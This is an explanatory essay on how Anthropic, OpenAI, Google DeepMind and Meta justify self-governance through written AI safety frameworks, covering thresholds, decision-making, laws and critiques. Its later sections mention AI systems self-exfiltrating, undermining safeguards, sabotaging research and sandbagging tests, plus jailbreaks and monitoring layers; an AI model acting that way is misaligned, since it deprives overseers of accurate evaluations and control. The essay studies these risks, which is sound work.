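# How Frontier AI Developers Justify Governing Themselves Through Written Safety Frameworks

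## What the safety frameworks are and how companies came to publish them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published one. All four are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework. Meta, which makes the Llama and Muse models, published a Frontier AI Framework in 2025. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced Meta's updated version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

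The frameworks cover only very large-scale harm. OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Other company policies cover most everyday complaints about AI, such as bias or bad advice. All four companies' frameworks cover biological weapons, and most have also covered cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

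The frameworks began as self-regulation, meaning each company wrote and enforced its own rules, without legal penalties. Laws now cover some of the same matters, but each company still chooses which dangers to address, designs most of the tests and judges the results. Since 2023, the four developers have had to explain publicly why they should do this themselves.

### From test to decision

Safety frameworks are built from if-then commitments. In each one, the company promises that if a model shows a stated ability, stated safeguards will be in place before the company goes further. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, describes in some detail how such a commitment applies to the risk of biological weapons.

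OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how a harm could happen. It tracks a danger closely only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons meet all five conditions.

OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to find out how much help a determined attacker could extract. Specialists wrote the biological tests, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. Each automated test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. If the model reaches that score, the company can order a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to draw out the dangerous ability by hand. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users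 may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention. To decide whether a model meets a threshold, OpenAI's reviewers consider its test scores, how reliable the tests were, and any other evidence they have.

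If the model is rated High, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to the public. OpenAI might train the model to refuse harmful requests and check that the refusals hold up against jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around them), monitor use to catch attackers in time, or limit access to people it trusts. If the model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified them when it published the document in April 2025.

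Staff put the evidence into two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on the safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote. The standard also requires judgment, because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for doing so.

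The other companies set different thresholds. Google DeepMind (2024), in the first version of its framework, set one biological threshold for help to amateurs and another for help to experts. It planned "early warning" tests that a model would trip before reaching a threshold, and aimed to repeat them with every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing effort behind a model. If a model tripped the warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other measures such as more precise tests.

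Meta (2025) defined its thresholds by outcome. It asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. If so, Meta would stop development unless it could reduce the risk. If a model would give significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta would withhold it until it had reduced the risk.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a different structure again. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include automated filters, access controls and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. Each AI Safety Level is a numbered set of safeguards, and the name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories. For models that could help a well-funded team to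 develop new weapons, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

### Who writes the rules and who can change them

Company staff write the frameworks, sometimes after consulting outside experts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors. The decision needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team approved each release. Google DeepMind's first framework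 did not name a decision-maker.

Outsiders are involved mostly at the company's invitation. OpenAI commits to using independent testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". Anthropic goes further and commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

Anthropic also controls changes to its rules. Its chief executive and scaling officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Between September 2023 and July 2026, the company issued nine versions and published a log of the differences. When it reviewed its first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months in its new policy, arguing that rushed tests were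 worse. No law required Anthropic to disclose the lapse, and its reason for the extension was sensible, but the company was assessing its own lapse and changing its own deadline.

OpenAI has made larger changes. In 2023 it tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, as a catastrophic risk. In 2025 it moved persuasion to other policies because it no longer met the criteria. OpenAI also said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.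 Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework and that most of the document dated back to 2023.

### How the frameworks came about

Governments were involved from the start. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to test their models before release. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

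The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, and promoted the idea under the name "responsible capability scaling", a phrase Google DeepMind later used in its own framework. OpenAI published a "beta" version of its framework on 18 December 2023. OpenAI (2023) rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical, and would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. It presented the framework as another way to meet its White House commitments, acknowledged the scaling policies others had published, and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar ones.

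Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024 and aimed to put it into effect by early 2025. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only three companies had published frameworks until then, and the commitments made doing so an expectation for the industry. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. Each company set its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for falling short.

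Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the next summit opened in Paris, and cited the Seoul commitments in its opening lines. Anthropic welcomed the spread of such plans in a statement on the summit, and said governments needed to enforce transparency about them.

The frameworks are hard to describe as a purely private initiative, because each appeared after a government had asked for commitments of some kind, and Meta published its framework just before a deadline. Still, no statute compelled any of the four companies to publish, and Anthropic did so early.

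### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws now require some of what the companies once did voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a report by The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose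 models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Under it, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

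Publishing a framework is therefore partly a legal duty, but most of the content is still the company's choice. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must describe how it sets its thresholds and comply with the framework it publishes, but the law does not set the thresholds itself. GovAI says the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules, which may partly explain why the laws leave so much to the companies.

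Two of the companies now keep their legal duties and their own policies in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the legal one depends on statutory limits for computing power. Anthropic likewise calls its scaling policy voluntary and deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. This separation lets the companies promise more than the law demands, but it probably also lets them withdraw some of those extra promises without changing the document that regulators enforce.

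### Where the companies give their reasons

The companies defend these arrangements in several kinds of text, which differ considerably as evidence. The most familiar is the announcement. When Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its policy, it said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Meta called its 2026 update "more rigorous" than the original. Such posts reliably show which reasons a company wants the public to hear, but not whether those reasons determined the decision, and claims like "more rigorous" need to be checked against the framework.

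A framework's text is good evidence of what a company has undertaken because it contains the definitions and exceptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version opens with a "voluntary framework" and separates Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry. The two versions show that the promise changed. A policy's text is a much weaker guide to motive, even when the company explains itself, as Anthropic did.

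Essays by insiders can help explain a company's motives. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, published a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day of the release. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, and he noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though it was easy to think otherwise. Few corporate announcements are that blunt. Karnofsky said the views were his own, so the essay is evidence of how one well-placed person reasoned, not of what the board thought.

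Executives who testify before lawmakers answer the lawmakers' questions on the record. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable models. Such testimony shows what a company was ready to defend under questioning then, but it does not commit the company to support any particular bill, and the witness is speaking to people with power over the business.

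Lobbying letters show more than general policy papers about how a company applies its principles when money is at stake. A company that writes to a legislator about a draft law has to say which clauses it wants kept, changed or removed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to enact safety and security requirements, but that alone doesn't show how the company would respond to a specific duty with a specific fine. A letter would show this, though it would still be advocacy, and the company may have made its real objection in a meeting that left no public record.

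## Anthropic presents its policy as internal discipline and an example to rivals

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, the first of the four companies to do so, and has since explained what it hoped to gain. The dangers it had in mind did not exist yet. Anthropic recalled in 2026 that language models were then little more than chat programs, whereas they now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. The company could not predict when a model would become dangerous, so it wrote if-then commitments and described in detail only the safeguards it expected to need soon. It left the levels from ASL-4 upward largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

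When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it argued that the governance of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", a phrase it repeated in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The phrase means that safeguards should match the danger, the rules should improve with experience, and other companies should be able to adopt them. Anthropic said its goal since 2023 had been to offer an example that others might draw on when writing their own policies.

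The 2024 revision also shows what "iterative" meant in practice. Besides the late round of tests, Anthropic reported that it had changed the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one field could not establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, and then removed several precise requirements. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, using whatever tests were then most accurate. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or prove too cautious. That is a fair point about a young science, but the change made the policy depend less on written rules and more on the judgement of the people applying them, and the 2026 rewrite went much further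 in the same direction.

With that rewrite, in February 2026, Anthropic set out its "theory of change", or how it had expected the policy to affect behaviour inside and outside the company. It had hoped the policy would discipline Anthropic itself, start a race to the top among developers and build agreement about the risks. For models with the most dangerous abilities, it had counted on working with governments. The company concluded that the policy had largely succeeded in disciplining Anthropic and starting the race, but that little agreement about the risks had formed and governments had moved slowly.

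### An internal forcing function

Anthropic wanted its policy to act as a forcing function, a constraint that makes people do important work they might otherwise put off. Staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, so anyone who wanted the launch would need the safeguards too. Safety work often requires several departments to cooperate and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

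Anthropic's best evidence that its policy works as internal discipline is its ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 the company published plans for four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls would adjust the safeguards for different groups of users. AI models called classifiers would screen users' requests and Claude's answers in real time. A slower monitoring system would scan conversations with a cheap model and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, and a rapid-response procedure would deal with newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It says the need to comply led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers at a reasonable cost to the company. The timing supports this account, because staff were designing the protections at least seven months before the company activated them.

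However, the classifiers did not run on about 133 million chats by contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is a long gap in a safeguard the company regarded as mandatory. Anthropic disclosed it in a Risk Report, a type of document introduced in version 3.0 of the policy, so the policy's newer transparency rules helped expose a failure under its older safeguard rules.

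Anthropic has also held models back. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of the Mythos models, which the company first had in February 2026 but did not release generally until June, when stronger protections against cyberattacks were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. On 30 November the company announced a six-week delay to its latest model (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in general releases so that safety and security could keep up with development.

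These delays are expensive, which makes them fairly persuasive evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence that the policy caused it to do so. The current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks, which were the reason for the Mythos delay. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as ready to extend the November delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That is a cautious chief executive's decision, and another chief executive might be satisfied sooner.

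A forcing function can also push people towards the wrong work, because a team with a fixed rule to meet will spend time on it even when other dangers are greater. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was glad to undo some old requirements because he felt they were "distorting our safety efforts". Anthropic tried to solve this in version 3.0 by keeping the public targets but making them easier to change.

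### How the race to the top works

Anthropic's larger hope was to influence other companies. It uses "race to the top" to mean competition in which developers copy one another's safety practices instead of dropping them to get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people whom rivals want to hire.

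Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he writes, and whenever one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works without central direction, which leads people to underestimate it.

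The mechanism is plausible, since a company that keeps losing researchers for the same reason has an incentive to address it. But Amodei does not name any practice or company, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. His account also depends on candidates knowing and caring about the practice. A researcher may well choose an employer for its published safety research, but probably not for the wording of a redaction rule.

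Customers can also reward weaker safeguards. Constantin reports Amodei's remark that rivals sometimes win business by criticizing Anthropic's biological safeguards, which are so strict that biologists joke about them. A biologist whose legitimate questions keep setting off a filter has a good reason to buy from a company with a looser one. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he has not shown whether it does more to strengthen or to weaken safeguards that users find annoying.

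He also acknowledges a drawback of the strategy. It works to some extent when Anthropic is behind, but Anthropic can influence other companies more when it leads, and a leading company speeds up the whole field.

### Did rivals copy the policy?

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of Anthropic announcing its own policy. That timing fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind. OpenAI followed after three months and acknowledged earlier scaling policies, while Google DeepMind took eight months.

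Government pressure also explains the timing. The White House commitments came before any of the frameworks, the British government asked for safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit, and the Seoul commitments set the deadline that Meta met. Companies therefore had good reasons to publish a framework in this period even without Anthropic's example.

Both explanations can be true, because a government can ask for a safety policy without dictating its contents, and Anthropic had published an example six weeks before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic probably had the most influence on the form of the other frameworks, which tie safeguards to levels of ability, and the least on the decision to publish them. The similarity of form is imperfect evidence of that influence, because people at several companies could have taken the idea from the same source. Of the four companies, OpenAI is the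 most likely to have followed Anthropic's example and Meta the least likely.

Anthropic also points out that some companies have added classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. This could be better evidence of its influence than the frameworks are, since a specific technique is easier to trace than a general idea. But Anthropic does not name the companies or show that they got the technique from its work.

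### Thresholds that gave no clear answer

Anthropic had also expected to use its thresholds to persuade other developers and governments to act. When a model reached a threshold, the company would apply the safeguards itself and then present its evidence to them. Anthropic says this mostly failed because it often could not tell whether a model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's main example is biology. Its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly and easily, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It looked for better evidence, including by supporting a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Mowshowitz records in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*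 (2026) that in October Amodei referred to "concerning results" from trials of how much models help people with biology. That suggests the evidence had become more worrying since February, though Amodei did not say that it had settled the question.

The threshold for automated AI research has been just as awkward to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for all future models clearly more capable than the previous one.

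Anthropic has since revised the definition repeatedly. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, fitting two years of ordinary progress into one, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. For example, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

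AI tools might greatly speed up research while something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case would not cross the threshold, because the slowing force might continue to offset the faster research. The company reasonably wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

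When it has been unclear whether a model met the condition for stricter safeguards, Anthropic has applied them anyway. This protects the public if the model does turn out to be dangerous, but it gives others little reason to act, because failing to rule out a danger is a weak argument for telling a government that it has arrived. Ambiguity also weakens the if-then commitment. If nobody can establish whether a model has met the condition, the company decides what to do using its own judgement, which the written threshold was supposed to limit.

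### Governments were slower than Anthropic hoped

The 2023 policy deferred the hardest problems. Anthropic knew that at later thresholds it would probably need defences against the intelligence services of powerful states, and it expected to need governments' help to build them. In February 2026 it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, a model's trained parameters. RAND's highest security standard, SL5, aims to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. RAND judged that meeting it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

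That help had not arrived. Anthropic wrote that policymakers had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level in the United States. It had assumed that crossing thresholds would make the dangers clear and get governments involved. It now describes government involvement as a long-term project that will not come about automatically as AI improves.

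The February verdict is somewhat out of date. The White House Accord of September 2026 recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Amodei noted this similarity when he proposed binding legislation in November. But the accord does not provide the security assistance that the highest levels would need.

### What version 3.0 put in place

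Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It says it rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called this change a breach of promises many people had relied on.

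The new policy's split between company plans and industry recommendations matters most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this stage make a strong argument that even the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer keep its own staff, including the chief executive, from getting around its internal rules on using the models. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for signs of trouble, and systematically test Claude's behaviour. It expects to lead the industry but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by itself.

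In Version 3.0, Anthropic also replaced most lists of future safeguards with descriptions of what a developer's arguments should be able to show, leaving open how to show it. It had found specifying controls years ahead too rigid. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments.

Goals with target dates now serve as the forcing function. Anthropic publishes them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to report on its progress and to try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. Anthropic hopes other developers will publish their own roadmaps.

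The record so far is mixed. Anthropic met one goal almost three months early by building a system that finds ways around the biological weapons filters better than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. In 24 comparisons with the best human entries, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the system won 23 and tied one. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic postponed the first phase of another project, on extreme security measures, from May to September to work on more ordinary security improvements. It then reported that it had broadly succeeded, although it had given less attention to physical security than planned.

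The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a target of 1 October 2026 for systematic checks that Claude's training and behaviour fit its Constitution, the company's published account of how the model should act. Anthropic did much of this work, but it stopped the routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and it tested its own safety arguments less extensively than intended. On 19 October it retired the goal and said it would consider what should replace it. The only dedicated alignment goal left was to keep the public Constitution up to date. Anthropic publishes its old goals beside the outcomes, so readers can see these changes, but the company sets the targets, grades the results and decides when to drop a goal.

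The other main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic would have had little reason to raise the estimate if it used the reports only for publicity. Mowshowitz still complained that Anthropic had conceded versions of his objections at several points in the August report without changing its conclusions.

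Anthropic made four smaller revisions to the policy between April and July 2026. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need the Trust's approval. Another guarantees that at least 200 employees will see each report unredacted, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance would have seen it. In November Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

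Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they can publish their disagreements.

Anthropic has already tried the process voluntarily. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's original review found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. A reviewer can therefore check the company by embarrassing it in public, but cannot overrule it. Under the current procedure, reviewers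 receive a report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

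## OpenAI presents its framework as preparation for measurable dangers

OpenAI began its case for the Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, by writing that the study of catastrophic AI risks "has fallen far short of where we need to be". It proposed to close the gap by measuring models' dangerous abilities. If staff test a model for a specific dangerous ability during training as well as before release, they can watch the ability grow, forecast when it will become a threat, and start early on protections that cannot be built in the week before a launch, such as stronger security against theft.

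OpenAI also promises, in the April 2025 version, to publish the tests it ran for each major release, the results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead. For a model above the High threshold, it promises to describe the safeguards too. It may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases for which the company had already published such findings, including GPT-4o and o1.

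A written definition of a danger level is valuable when a model gets close to that level. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, outsiders could look up what Critical meant in a document published sixteen months earlier. But OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework soon afterwards, which weakens its claim to be prepared.

### How the purpose changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's 2023 framework resembled a research programme. Its "central thesis" was that safety requires "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". OpenAI called its risk levels speculative and planned a scorecard showing each model's risk before and after safeguards. It also planned to repeat its risk tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

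By April 2025, the emphasis had moved to making safeguards work. OpenAI said its models had so far been safe to release in the areas it tracked because their abilities were limited, but that it was now "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its test score matters less than whether its safeguards work. Under the beta, staff were to retest a model after adding safeguards to see whether its risk score had fallen. OpenAI now called this method flawed and promised to assess each safeguard separately. It was probably right, since a jailbreak can still work on a model that refuses every question in a standard test.

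OpenAI also wrote more about benefits in 2025. It said it wanted to "safely unlock the beneficial uses" of advanced AI, and it introduced each danger alongside the good that the same ability could do, such as finding cures. At the same time, it weakened some of the beta's commitments. OpenAI had planned yearly safety drills and promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. It now gives the drills lower priority than continuous attempts to break its safeguards, and outside testing depends on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The newer version is more practical, but it guarantees outsiders fewer chances to check the company's work.

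### Choosing which dangers to track

OpenAI calls the dangers it follows most closely Tracked Categories. To qualify, a risk has to meet all five of these conditions:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the harm.
- Measurable: it can build or borrow tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could plausibly reach the framework's threshold for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
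- Net new: without frontier AI, that kind of attacker could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three categories of risk met OpenAI's conditions in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes that Meta's framework, published ten weeks earlier, had partly informed the conditions, and that OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. Those footnotes are better evidence that companies learned from one another than the timing of the first frameworks is.

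The conditions let OpenAI concentrate on a few extreme risks, but they can also exclude a serious one. In 2023 the company tracked nuclear weapons together with biological and chemical ones. In 2025 it removed nuclear weapons from its main list, explaining that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get and that it could not fully study the danger outside a classified setting. This is a sensible reason to involve the government, as OpenAI says it will. But a danger can then leave the list because a private company cannot measure it well, even if the danger is as great as before.

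### What High and Critical mean

Under OpenAI's framework, an ability is High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it brings a meaningful new risk with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

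For self-improvement, High means that a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or a generation of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

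OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened interval. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz calculates that by the time anyone had confirmed several months of progress at that speed, the company would have advanced at least three generations. OpenAI calls this sign a "lagging indicator", so it presumably hopes to detect the superhuman researcher first.

OpenAI intends the High level for self-improvement partly as an advance warning. It reasons that it will need large investments in security, operations and safety research by the time a model reaches Critical, so it should have made significant progress on them when a model reaches High. This is its most persuasive argument for preparedness, but the only specific safeguard it requires at High in this category is stronger security.

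### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group can only advise OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster".

The board is the one check that leadership cannot override. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Directors need information to use that power. In the 2023 beta, OpenAI promised to send them a monthly report and other documentation without being asked, and said leadership would consult them about who sat on the advisory group. The 2025 text contains none of these promises.

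### Dangers that do not fit the criteria

Mowshowitz's main objection is that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". If a capable system causes harm in a way that nobody has described, OpenAI will have no test, threshold or safeguard ready for it. He thinks a company that defends only against the dangers it can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially once models can act on their own.

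Mowshowitz's best example is persuasion. In the beta, OpenAI defined Critical persuasion as content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Mowshowitz argues that people might be unable to undo this kind of harm because the model would have persuaded them not to try. OpenAI points to its criteria and also says that many of the problems need a society-wide response, such as standards for showing where content came from. That answer is fair for political advertising but weak for the extreme case, because a label would do little against a message that could convince almost anyone.

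At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman called models' ability to manipulate and persuade "one of my areas of greatest concern", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He also proposed that an agency should block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape, as SecurityWeek reported. By April 2025, OpenAI's framework had no tracked category for either danger.

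OpenAI partly answers the wider objection with its Research Categories, which cover dangers that do not yet meet the five conditions. These are self-replication, prolonged autonomous action, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests). OpenAI promises to study how each could cause harm, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". Some of the categories already have consequences. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked category and staff find that it tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's case for releasing it must hold up despite that tendency. But no Research Category has a threshold at which OpenAI must stop.

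Sandbagging, when a model hides its abilities during testing, is an especially serious problem for a framework built on measurement because it makes the tests unreliable. OpenAI says it will find ways to draw out the model's real ability or assume a cautious upper estimate, but staff would have to suspect sandbagging before doing either.

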